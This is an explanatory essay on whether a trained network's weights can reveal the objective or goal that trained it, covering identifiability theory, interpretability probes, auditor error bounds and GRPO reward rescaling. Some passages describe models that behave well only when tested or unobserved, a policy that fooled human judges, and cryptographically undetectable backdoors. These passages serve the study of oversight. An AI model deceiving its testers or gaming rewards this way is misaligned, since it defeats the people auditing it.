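# When different training objectives leave indistinguishable internal traces in a network

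## Training objectives, internal traces and learned goals

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights through many small changes, each meant to improve the network's score on the training objective, a quantity the developers have chosen. After training, the weights remain, together with whatever they produce when the network runs. An internal trace of training is anything of this kind that a researcher can measure.

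Two different training objectives can leave the same traces in a network. When they do, no one can tell from the finished network alone which objective produced it, however good their instruments. This matters because the training objective is an imperfect guide to what goals an AI system has learned, and developers would like to find those goals by inspecting the system. Identifiability theory, the branch of statistics that studies what evidence can determine, can be used to work out how much such an inspection could show.

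### How training changes a network

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and an adjustable number called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* call the output the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. Large networks have billions of weights. Their units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

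One unit is enough to show how training works. Suppose someone wants a program that recognises cows in photographs. They collect pictures and label each one 1 for "cow" or 0 for "no cow". Training on examples that come with the right answer attached is supervised learning. As it happens, every cow in the collection stands on grass, and the pictures without cows show streets and kitchens with no grass in them. To keep the arithmetic short, let the unit receive only two inputs: x₁ is 1 if the picture contains a cow-shaped outline, and x₂ is 1 if it contains grass. (A real network receives pixels, and its earlier layers have to learn features like these.) The unit computes

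z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and then squeezes z into a probability of "cow", p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The training objective here is a loss, a number that training reduces. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the unit assigns to the correct label. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss changes as each weight increases, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a unit of this kind, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the slope as (p − y) × x, where y is the correct label and x is the input attached to the weight. The bias behaves like a weight whose input is always 1.

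Both weights and the bias start at zero, and the first picture shows a cow on grass, so x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = 1. Then z = 0, p = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The slope is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5 for the cow weight, the grass weight and the bias. With a step size of 0.1, all three move from 0 to 0.05. On the same picture, z is now 0.15, p has risen to 0.54 and the loss has fallen to 0.62. Training repeats this update, often millions of times.

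The cow weight and the grass weight moved by exactly the same amount, and they always will, because every picture in the collection has either both features or neither. In a picture of a street, both inputs are 0, so both slopes are 0 and only the bias changes. Any difference between the two weights at the start of training therefore remains at the end.

Jurafsky and Martin note that a single unit can start from zero, but neural networks start from small random values, so starting differences are normal. Suppose two units both start with a bias of 0, one with a cow weight of 1 and a grass weight of −1, and the other with these weights swapped. If a third of the pictures show cows and each update averages over the whole collection, both units eventually reach a bias of −4 and weights that add up to 8. The first unit then has a cow weight of 5 and a grass weight of 3, and the second has 3 and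 5.

| Photograph | Cow weight 5, grass weight 3 | Cow weight 3, grass weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Street, no cow | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cow on a beach | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Empty meadow | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The two units trained on the same data with the same objective. They give the same output for every picture of the kind they trained on, but different outputs for the pictures of the beach and the meadow.

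Image classifiers can fail to recognise an animal when its surroundings change. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of a commercial image-recognition service for several pictures of cows. In an alpine pasture, the service reported a cow with a confidence of 0.99. For a picture taken by the sea, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. The paper's main experiment used automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from the cameras it had trained on and 41% from other cameras in the same region. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate still more than doubled on the new cameras, so distant scenery is probably not the whole explanation.

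Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the name "shortcut" to a decision rule that does well on data resembling the training set but fails elsewhere. In their toy example, a network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It could use shape, but it could also count white pixels, because the moons are smaller, or use the object's location, because the training pictures put stars in two of the corners and moons in the other two. Tests on more pictures of the same sort cannot show which of the three rules the network uses. By moving the objects, they found that their network had learned to use location.

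Newer vision models still use backgrounds to identify objects. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (November 2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig tested 35 models on objects pasted onto backgrounds that suited them less and less. Every model's accuracy fell steadily, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched backgrounds and the worst. When six representative models were shown the background with the object painted out, they still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. But removing the natural background and keeping the object lowered accuracy by only 12 to 16 points, so these models rely mainly on the object and also use its surroundings. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) hypothesizes that such correlations persist in large models trained on both images and text, even though their training does not aim at a fixed set of labels.

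### Rewards, policies and learned goals

It is more natural to speak of goals when a network acts than when it classifies. A classifier that relies on grass makes mistakes, but it would be odd to say that it wants grass. Reinforcement learning trains a network to act, using a reward function that gives its actions a numerical score in place of labels. The network serves as a policy, a rule for turning inputs into actions, and training changes its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how developers train systems such as GPT-4. They first train a network on a vast body of data, then apply reinforcement learning with a reward function that is itself learned from human judgements.

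Suppose a drone equipped with the cow recogniser earns a reward of 1 for landing beside a cow. On the training farm, the cows stay in a single paddock, which has the only grass in the area, so a policy of steering towards either cows or grass earns full reward. The drone is then moved to a second farm, where the paddock is empty and the cows are on the beach. If it crashes into the barn, its skills have failed to carry over, which Ngo and colleagues call capability misgeneralization. If it avoids the barn and lands safely in the empty paddock, its skills have carried over but it has used them to pursue the wrong outcome, which they call goal misgeneralization. A trained network's learned goal is the outcome it pursues across situations like these.

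The reward function in this story was correct, and it would have given no reward for the empty paddock. In other cases the reward function is at fault. Ngo and colleagues retell a well-known example in which human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the judges rewarded it. A developer can fix that kind of error by writing a better reward function or by judging more carefully. Changing the drone's reward function would make no difference unless the training farm also changed, because the reward was already correct on every flight.

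*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, its standard vocabulary for distinguishing a training objective from a learned goal. It separated what a system is "optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for". For example, a bottle cap's designer searched among possible shapes for one that keeps water in, but the cap itself searches for nothing and has no goal. A trained network, however, might run a search of its own, predicting the results of possible plans and picking those that score well on a criterion represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues called this inner criterion the mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below", and the training objective the base objective. Earlier discussions had used the phrase "optimization daemons",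 which they wanted to retire because of its human overtones.

"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" describes an agent trained on mazes in which every door is red. One reward function gives 1 for reaching a door and another gives 1 for reaching something red, and the two never differ in the training mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to either the doors or the red objects. The paper introduced the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making the mesa-objective, the goal a learned optimizer pursues, match the training objective. It introduced "outer alignment" for the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers intended.

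Researchers disagree about how much internal structure a network needs before it counts as having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicit search, while Ngo and colleagues allow goals that a network represents only implicitly in its weights and activations.

### Three questions about one network

Three questions about a trained network are easy to run together:

- Which objective trained it?
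- What does it compute?
- What goal does it have, if any?

The developer's records show which objective was used to train the cow recogniser, but the weights may not. If a second developer had used the same photographs to train a grass recogniser from the same starting weights, the labels would have been the same 1s and 0s, so every update and the finished unit would have been the same too.

The unit is small enough that we can write what it now computes as a single formula: three times cow shape plus five times grass, minus four, passed through the activation function. We could not have derived this formula from the training objective, because the same objective also produced a unit with the two weights swapped.

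The recogniser arguably has no goal, but the drone may have one. Describing that goal means saying what the drone would do on farms it has never seen, and perhaps also what inside it causes that behaviour. Records of the training rewards are not enough to identify the goal, because a drone that pursues grass and a drone that pursues cows can have identical records. It is much harder to say whether a full account of the computation would be enough.

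### Why look inside

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and activations to understand how it produces its outputs. They call this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, which gives them only the outputs. One common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from the activations. A more ambitious aim is to find circuits, parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives an early example from a vision model, in which a unit that detects cars draws on units that detect wheels and checks that the wheels are below the car.

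The cow recogniser shows the appeal of looking inside a network. A tester with black-box access discovers that it relies on grass only if they think to try an empty meadow or a cow on a beach. Someone who can read the weights sees this directly from the 3 and the 5. Real networks are much harder to read because nobody has labelled their inner features "cow shape" and "grass", but their activations sometimes hold information that the output doesn't reveal. Bersch and colleagues examined one vision model patch by patch and found pictures that it misclassified even though many patches, read separately, pointed to the right object. A simple method that used the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points on the pictures used to develop it.

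People have hoped that the case for looking inside a network is even stronger for goals. Behaviour leaves goals in doubt partly because testers can try only a limited number of situations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hope that knowing a model's values or goals would let people predict what it will do in untested situations. A capable system might also behave well because it is being tested. Ngo and colleagues describe policies that act as intended most of the time and misbehave only where they predict that nobody will notice. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares testing for deceit through conversation to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but is not reliable.

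Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. In their account, the mesa-objective directs what an optimizing network does after training. If a goal is something inside the network, as this account also suggests, then the inside is the obvious place to look for it.

Amodei hopes that AI models can eventually be given a "brain scan", a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as tendencies to deceive or to seek power. In his essay, he says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team deliberately planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Such exercises, called auditing games, have since become a prominent way to measure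 how useful the tools are. Their advantage is that the results can be checked against a known flaw. But that flaw is usually planted through a short and narrow bout of extra training, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether success at finding planted behaviours carries over to those that arise in ordinary training.

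## What it means for an objective to be identifiable

Training left one version of the cow recogniser with a cow weight w₁ of 5, a grass weight w₂ of 3 and a bias b of −4. Different starting weights led to 3, 5 and −4. Suppose a tester can't see these numbers and can only show the unit more pictures like those it was trained on. A picture of a street gives z = b, and a cow on grass gives z = w₁ + w₂ + b. From these two outputs, the tester can work out that the bias is −4 and that the weights add up to 8. But weights of 5 and 3 give the same outputs as 3 and 5, or 100 and −92, so the tester can't work out each weight, however many such pictures they use.

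### Hypotheses that predict the same evidence

*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) developed a general theory of such problems for models with a finite number of parameters. Each setting of the parameters predicts how often every result should occur. Two settings are observationally equivalent if they make identical predictions, and a setting is identifiable if no other setting is observationally equivalent to it. Identifiability therefore concerns what someone could learn from an unlimited supply of one kind of evidence.

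All the settings that predict the same evidence form an equivalence class. For the tester, the class contains every pair of weights that adds up to 8, together with a bias of −4. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) also defines identifiability for quantities calculated from the parameters. Such a quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent settings. The sum of the two weights is therefore identifiable, but the cow weight is not. Extra assumptions can make the class smaller. For example, a tester who knows that both weights started at zero can infer that they moved together throughout training and must both be 4.

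An inspector may be able to answer a question about safety without knowing everything about a system. For example, if every goal consistent with the evidence would make a drone land safely, the inspector can conclude that it will land safely without knowing which of those goals it has.

Assigning probabilities to the hypotheses doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone might start out thinking that the drone rewarded for landing beside cows is nine times as likely to pursue cows as grass. Both hypotheses predict the same flights on the training farm, so after a thousand flights the odds are still nine to one. Dufour and Hsiao note that Bayesian statistics, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, can handle unidentifiable parameters without formal trouble. But we can learn something new about a parameter from an experiment only if the parameter is identifiable in the ordinary sense.

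Rothenberg also proved a test for local identifiability. A setting of the parameters is locally identifiable if no other setting close by is observationally equivalent to it. Under mild conditions, this is true exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular. The matrix measures how much the probabilities of the results respond to small changes in the parameters, and it is nonsingular when every combination of small changes has some effect on those probabilities.

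To apply the test to the cow recogniser, suppose that it answers "cow" at random with probability p. Each picture then contributes p(1 − p) times the products of its inputs, where the bias counts as having an input of 1. With cows in a third of the pictures, the matrix is:

| | Cow weight | Grass weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow weight | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Grass weight | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
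| Bias | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

The rows for cow and grass are the same, so the matrix is singular. Raising the cow weight slightly and lowering the grass weight by the same amount changes nothing the tester can observe. If the tester adds pictures of empty meadows, the rows differ and all three numbers become identifiable.

A network with several layers can pass this local test even if very different weights would compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output for any input.

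### Levels of evidence

A tester with better access can examine more than a network's answers to familiar pictures. The table below is ordered from the least evidence to the most. Each row gives two cases that match on that evidence, and the last column gives what would separate them.

| Evidence | Two cases that match | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on training inputs | The unit with weights 5 and 3, and the unit with weights 3 and 5 | Their outputs for a cow on a beach |
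| Behaviour on all inputs | Two networks with the same outputs, only one of which also represents the time of day | Their activations |
| Activations on all inputs | Two networks that differ only in a weight leading out of a unit whose activation is always 0 | Their weights |
| Weights | A unit that reached 5, 3 and −4 through training, and a unit whose weights a programmer typed in | Their training histories |
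| Full training history | A cow recogniser and a grass recogniser trained on the same pictures from the same start | What the developers meant to build |

Here the full training history means the starting weights, every input with its label or reward, and every update. Each row includes all the evidence in the rows above it. Someone who has the weights can run the network on any input and record its activations, and the activations of the last layer are the outputs. Two networks that match on the evidence in one row therefore match on all the rows above, but may differ on the row below.

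Identifiability also depends on what the hypotheses are. In inferring the training objective from the weights, the hypotheses are the possible objectives and the weights are the evidence, but in inferring the weights from behaviour, the hypotheses are the possible weights. One inference may be possible when the other is not. The units with weights (5, 3) and (3, 5) were trained on the same objective, so a clear difference between two networks need not mean that their objectives differed.

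Two objectives are training-equivalent if they agree on everything the network encounters in training, even if they disagree elsewhere. A reward for landing beside cows and a reward for landing on grass are training-equivalent on the training farm. They would stop being equivalent if the drone landed on the grass even once while the cows were away. Training equivalence therefore depends on the training environment and what the policy tries there, as well as on the rewards.

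*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) raises the same possibility for language models. It proposes that developers find all the reward functions consistent with a model's behaviour, rather than pick one, and use this set to bound the probability of harmful actions.

Collecting more data only helps if the data are of a new kind, which is harder to arrange for an AI system than for most things statisticians study. An economist may lack data because nobody recorded certain prices, whereas *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's own policy helps determine what a tester can observe. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, all the tests it recognises give the same kind of evidence, and running more of them can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when tested.

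### What outputs reveal about the inside

The networks in the second row of the table have the same outputs but different activations. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, showed exactly which facts about a network's internals can be determined from its outputs. A network can be divided into a representation h, which turns an input into activations, and a head c, which turns those activations into an output. Together they make the predictor, f(x) = c(h(x)). Any pair of h and c that produces f is called a factorization of f.

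Sevetlidis proves that a property of the representation is identifiable from the predictor exactly when it is the same in every factorization of that predictor that we regard as possible. If the property is the same in all of them, we can determine it from any one of them. If it differs between two of them, no rule that uses only the outputs can give the right answer for both, because both have the same outputs.

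It is easy to construct factorizations that disagree. For the cow recogniser, take

h(x) = 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 4 and c(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Now suppose that the light in a picture shows what time it is, and let q(x) be that time. Build a second network with

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c′(u, v) = c(u).

For a cow on grass at noon, the original representation is 4 and the new one is (4, 12). For a street at nine in the evening, they are −4 and (−4, 21). The new head ignores the second number, so both networks output 0.98 for the cow and 0.02 for the street, and they agree on every other picture too. A probe could recover the time perfectly from the new representation, but it could recover nothing about the time from the original unless the photographer took the cows and the streets at different hours. We therefore can't tell from outputs alone whether a network represents the time of day, whether its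 representation is compressed, or whether its representation stays the same when the light changes. The average loss on a dataset provides even less information than the outputs, since networks with different outputs can have the same average loss.

Sevetlidis built such pairs from image classifiers. On a dataset of pictures in several visual styles, a probe could identify the style from the original activations 66.7% of the time. After Sevetlidis appended a style label to the activations, the probe was right every time, and the classifier's answers did not change. In another case, Sevetlidis appended information from a network trained to recognise how a picture had been altered, and a probe's accuracy at identifying the alteration rose from 59% to 79%. These results illustrate the theorem rather than test it, because the construction guarantees identical outputs. They do show that common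 probes respond to information that has no effect on the output.

The word "possible" in the criterion carries a lot of weight. If we know that the head gives a different output for every different representation, it can't discard anything, and the time of day has nowhere to hide. Knowledge of how training chooses among factorizations could also settle the matter. So could measuring the activations directly, which makes Sevetlidis's result an argument for looking inside networks. Someone who reads h′ finds the time of day, and someone who reads c′ finds that the output doesn't depend on it. (Whether a full set of weights has only one correct explanation is a further dispute.)

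A network's weights identify its training objective with certainty only if exactly one of the candidate objectives could have produced them.

### Representations that recur and representations that are right

Networks trained separately often have similar representations, although Sevetlidis's construction might suggest that networks with the same outputs could have almost anything inside them. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, argue that researchers have used one word for two different properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if training the same kind of model again gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches something real but unobserved in the process that generated the data. If ten cow recognisers, trained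 separately, all develop the same internal grass detector, their representations agree, but this agreement is not evidence that they contain a cow detector.

Real networks can't be expected to agree exactly, so Nelson and colleagues allow for a small error. They consider models whose outputs are the same after every successful training run. If the later layers change the distance between nearby activations by a factor of at most 1 + L, the earlier representations match up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). When L is zero, the match is exact, but reducing L a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001, reduces the error only about tenfold. This result extends earlier ones, which mostly covered the last layer before the output.

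The theorem does not contradict Sevetlidis's construction, because its condition on later layers excludes that case. A head that discards the time of day maps (4, 12) and (4, 21) to the same output, which shrinks the distance between them to zero. Real networks may discard information in this way, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is difficult to test. Their definition also concerns networks that have reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data. Real training runs stop earlier, and chance affects where they stop.

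### How often the best auditor must be wrong

The random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Because the seed can vary, a training objective leads to a probability distribution over sets of weights. If the distributions for two objectives overlap, some networks could have come from either objective.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between objectives A and B, trains one network on the chosen objective, and gives the weights to an auditor, who must guess the objective. Even with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the distribution of weights each objective produces, the auditor will sometimes be wrong if the two distributions overlap. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the distributions are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same event, and is 0 if they are identical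 and 1 if they don't overlap.

Any method of guessing picks out a set S of possible weights for which the auditor answers "A", and the auditor answers "B" for all other weights. Let P_A(S) and P_B(S) be the probabilities that training on A and on B gives weights in S. The auditor is right with probability

½ P_A(S) + ½ (1 − P_B(S)) = ½ + ½ (P_A(S) − P_B(S)).

The best method makes P_A(S) − P_B(S) as large as possible, and its largest possible value is, by definition, TV. The auditor achieves this by answering "A" whenever the weights are more probable under A. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

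(1 − TV)/2.

For example, suppose finished recognisers come in only two forms, one with more weight on cows and one with more weight on grass. If objective A produces the cow-heavy form in 55% of runs and objective B produces it in 45%, then TV is 0.1. The auditor does best by answering "A" for every cow-heavy network and "B" for every grass-heavy one, and is still wrong 45% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. If the percentages are 95 and 5, TV is 0.9 and the error rate is 5%. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) give the general rule, known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that any test will sometimes be wrong unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap.

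No interpretability tool can beat this bound. A probe, a circuit analysis and an AI model that inspects other models all take the weights and give an answer, so each divides the possible weights into those that lead to "A" and those that lead to "B". The formula already uses the best such division. A tool that makes random choices is a mixture of divisions, so it can't do better either. Good tools are still valuable because most methods of guessing are much worse than the best one.

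An auditor can do better by using other evidence, such as copies of the weights saved during training, or by examining more networks. In the 55–45 case, an auditor who went by the majority of 101 networks, all trained on the same objective, would be wrong only about 16% of the time. Researchers who study an objective can train 101 networks, but someone who has to approve a system usually has just one. An experiment can therefore show convincingly that two objectives have different effects on average, even though nobody could tell from a single network which objective produced it.

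The bound also assumes that both objectives are equally likely at the outset. If 99% of networks come from objective A, an auditor who always answers "A" is wrong only 1% of the time, but learns nothing from the weights and misses every network that came from B.

### Differences between seeds

Nobody can calculate these distributions for a large network, so researchers train several networks for each objective, using different seeds, and compare the results. If they train only one network per objective, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the objective or from the seed.

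*Why2Speak* (2026), for example, compares two reinforcement learning rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. On one measure of behaviour, the accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each score was statistically significant on its own. Someone who had run only the second seed would have concluded that the two rewards push behaviour in opposite directions, while from the third seed alone, the accuracy reward would seem to give the higher score. These scores measure behaviour, but comparing weights from a single seed per reward can mislead in the same way.

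Steady accuracy across training seeds doesn't guarantee that a network's other properties are steady. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that small changes to an input won't change a network's answer. Over ten seeds, this figure had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier study in which accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 50 seeds. The two studies used different networks and tasks, so the contrast isn't exact.

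Sevetlidis compared five training methods, using ten seeds for each. The networks learned to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in pictures with either water or land in the background. Sevetlidis matched the networks for performance, and average accuracy ranged only from 87.7% to 89.0%. After standard training, a probe could read the background from the activations with an average accuracy of 88.7% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A method that passed the representation through a bottleneck lowered this to 82.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If the results for each method follow a bell curve, an auditor who knew only a network's probe accuracy could tell which of these two methods had trained it and be wrong less than 2% of the time.

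Another method penalised changes in a network's activations when the picture was altered. It reduced the average size of these changes from 0.387 to 0.326, but the standard deviation across seeds was 0.098 for both this method and standard training. An auditor who knew only this measurement would misidentify the training method about 38% of the time. Ten seeds are too few to establish the shape of the distributions, so both error rates are rough.

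A fair comparison of objectives checks whether networks trained on different objectives differ more than networks trained on the same one. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) does this with ten networks for each of three objectives. The 45 possible pairs within each objective show how similar networks trained on the same objective normally are. Other training settings need to stay the same too. In *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning* (2022), Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues found on three sets of small images that networks had more similar activations when training took smaller steps or used more examples per update. If two objectives are trained with different step sizes, the differences between their networks may come from the step size.

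If a measurement reliably separates networks trained on two objectives, the objectives' distributions over weights must differ by at least as much as the measurement shows. If it doesn't, the distributions may still differ greatly in some other way. This limits what we can conclude from an experiment in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers could tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The paper argues that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable because networks can realise the same goal in many ways, though it concedes that the classifiers' own biases may explain the result. The data for the two tasks had different averages and spreads, so an auditor who ran the networks on well-chosen inputs might have told them apart.

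### Exact, statistical and computational indistinguishability

Two objectives are exactly indistinguishable from the weights if TV is 0. Every set of weights is then equally likely under both objectives, so an auditor can only guess which one was used. If TV is small but not 0, the objectives are statistically indistinguishable for practical purposes. An auditor can learn almost nothing from one network, but could identify the objective from a large enough collection of networks all trained on it.

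Computational indistinguishability, by contrast, allows the two distributions to be far apart. TV could even be close to 1, so that an auditor with unlimited computing power would almost never be wrong. But every efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, does hardly better than chance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, two kinds of trained model can be indistinguishable to every efficient test even when the tester has all the weights.

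A real auditor's error rate can therefore be close to 50% even when (1 − TV)/2 is close to zero. In that case, an auditor with vastly more computing power could in principle identify the objective from the weights. When two objectives are exactly indistinguishable, no amount of computing power would help, and the auditor needs other evidence, such as the developer's records.

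## Different objectives that produce exactly the same weights

Training uses an objective only to calculate updates. If two objectives give the same update at every step, they produce the same finished network, and an auditor who has only the weights can't do better than chance at telling which one was used. The two objectives may express the same aim with different numbers, or they may express different aims that coincided throughout training.

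### Equal updates lead to equal weights

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) describes training as a single map applied repeatedly to the weights. With all random numbers fixed in advance, the final weights depend only on the starting weights.

To compare objectives A and B, let θₜ be the weights after t updates. The optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into updates, may also keep a memory mₜ, such as a running average of earlier slopes. Each training step then has three parts:

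1. The program draws a batch of data, using the fixed random numbers and, in reinforcement learning, the current weights θₜ.
2. It calculates the gradient on that batch, which is the list of slopes of the objective, one for each weight.
3. The optimizer combines θₜ, mₜ and the gradient to give θₜ₊₁ and mₜ₊₁.

Suppose a run with objective A and a run with objective B have the same weights θₜ and optimizer memory mₜ, and draw the same batch. If A and B give the same gradient on that batch, the optimizer has the same inputs in both runs, so θₜ₊₁ and mₜ₊₁ are also the same. Both runs begin with the same weights and an empty memory, so if the gradients match at every step, the weights and memory match after every update.

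The argument also holds in reinforcement learning, where a network generates much of its own training data. The reward can affect that data only by changing the weights, so the data stays the same under A and B as long as the weights do. A and B need to give equal gradients only on the batches that training visits. If they do so for every choice of random numbers, they produce the same distribution over final weights (a total variation distance of 0).

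The cow weight and the grass weight in the recogniser moved together for a similar reason. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) proves that two parameters of one network change by equal amounts if they receive identical gradients at every step. The proof covers plain gradient descent and any other optimizer that computes each parameter's update from that parameter's own gradient history.

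### Rewards on different scales

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training language models by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a model on mathematics problems. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and the reward function scores them. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

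An update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. The rewards affect the update only through these advantages.

Suppose one developer gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while another gives 7 and 3. The model writes four answers, and the first and last are right.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
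| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 7, 3, 3, 7 | 5 | 2 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

(Some programs use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation. It turns each 1 into 0.87, but it does so in both rows.)

The same thing happens when you multiply all the rewards in a group by a positive number α and add a number β. The mean becomes α × mean + β, so subtracting it from each reward removes β. The standard deviation is also multiplied by α, so dividing by it removes α. *ViRA* (2026), which trains AI agents to inspect large images, proves that α and β can be different for every group. A developer could multiply the rewards for algebra questions by 4 and those for geometry questions by 0.01 without changing any update.

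If an answer can only succeed or fail, any two reward values give the same advantages as long as success earns more. *Shop-R1* (2025), which trains language models to imitate online shoppers, uses this to show that it makes no difference whether failure earns zero or a negative reward. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that in groups of two, only which answer has the higher reward matters, even when rewards can take many values. If every answer in a group has the same reward, all the advantages are 0, whatever that reward is.

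Some researchers see this as a defect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider answers that earn one point for each of two requirements they meet. In a group of two answers, rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages under GRPO as rewards of 0 and 2, and so the same updates. Liu, Dong and colleagues think an answer that meets both requirements should produce a stronger signal, so their method normalizes the reward for each requirement separately.

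Small penalties can have large effects for the same reason. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct, but one receives a small penalty because the agent zoomed in once more than it had to. *ViRA* shows that with N answers, that answer's advantage is −√(N − 1), however small the penalty. In a group of eight, it is about −2.6 whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.001. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave AI agents an extra reward for predicting their next observation, and varied its size over a tenfold range. Training collapsed at every setting. The paper shows that when every attempt in a group fails at the task, normalization cancels the size of the extra reward. The size matters when some attempts succeed, because the group then mixes the task reward with the extra one.

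### What breaks exact equality

Most programs use a slightly different formula. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero. If the constant is 0.0001, the advantages of right answers in the table become 0.99980 for the first developer and 0.99995 for the second. That difference is tiny, but if a third developer used rewards of 0.0001 and 0, the advantages would shrink to a third of their usual size.

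GRPO's clipping limits how far each update can change the probability of an answer. This limit depends on the advantages and the probabilities, so it is the same in both runs. But the runs can differ if a program caps the rewards before normalizing them. With a cap of 3, the second developer's four rewards all become 3, so the group has no effect on the weights.

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. *DeepSeekMath* puts this penalty in the loss, outside the advantage, so rescaling the reward doesn't change it. If the penalty is part of the reward, multiplying the other parts by 4 makes it weaker relative to them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling the parts of a summed reward separately can reverse which answer GRPO favours. For example, if a long correct answer earns 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, and a short wrong answer earns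 0 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, the correct answer is ahead by 1 to 0.5. Multiplying the brevity reward by 4 puts the wrong answer ahead by 2 to 1.

Computers also round the results of their calculations. *SetGRPO* (2026) applied three rescalings to saved groups of answers and compared the resulting updates with the originals. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in exactly the same direction, was between 0.9995 and 0.9998. The test covered only single updates, and small differences might grow over a long run. Kwok and colleagues found that slightly changing one weight early in training reliably made two otherwise identical runs end with different weights. Networks that had already been through a first stage of training were far more stable. GRPO usually starts from such a network, so rounding may affect it less.

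Repeating a training run exactly takes care, even with the same objective. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. For example, a computer that keeps three digits gets 100 from (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, but 101 from 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum, the random numbers and the order of the data while training a language model with 1.6 billion weights. As a result, anyone can replay any step on various kinds of hardware and get exactly the same bits.

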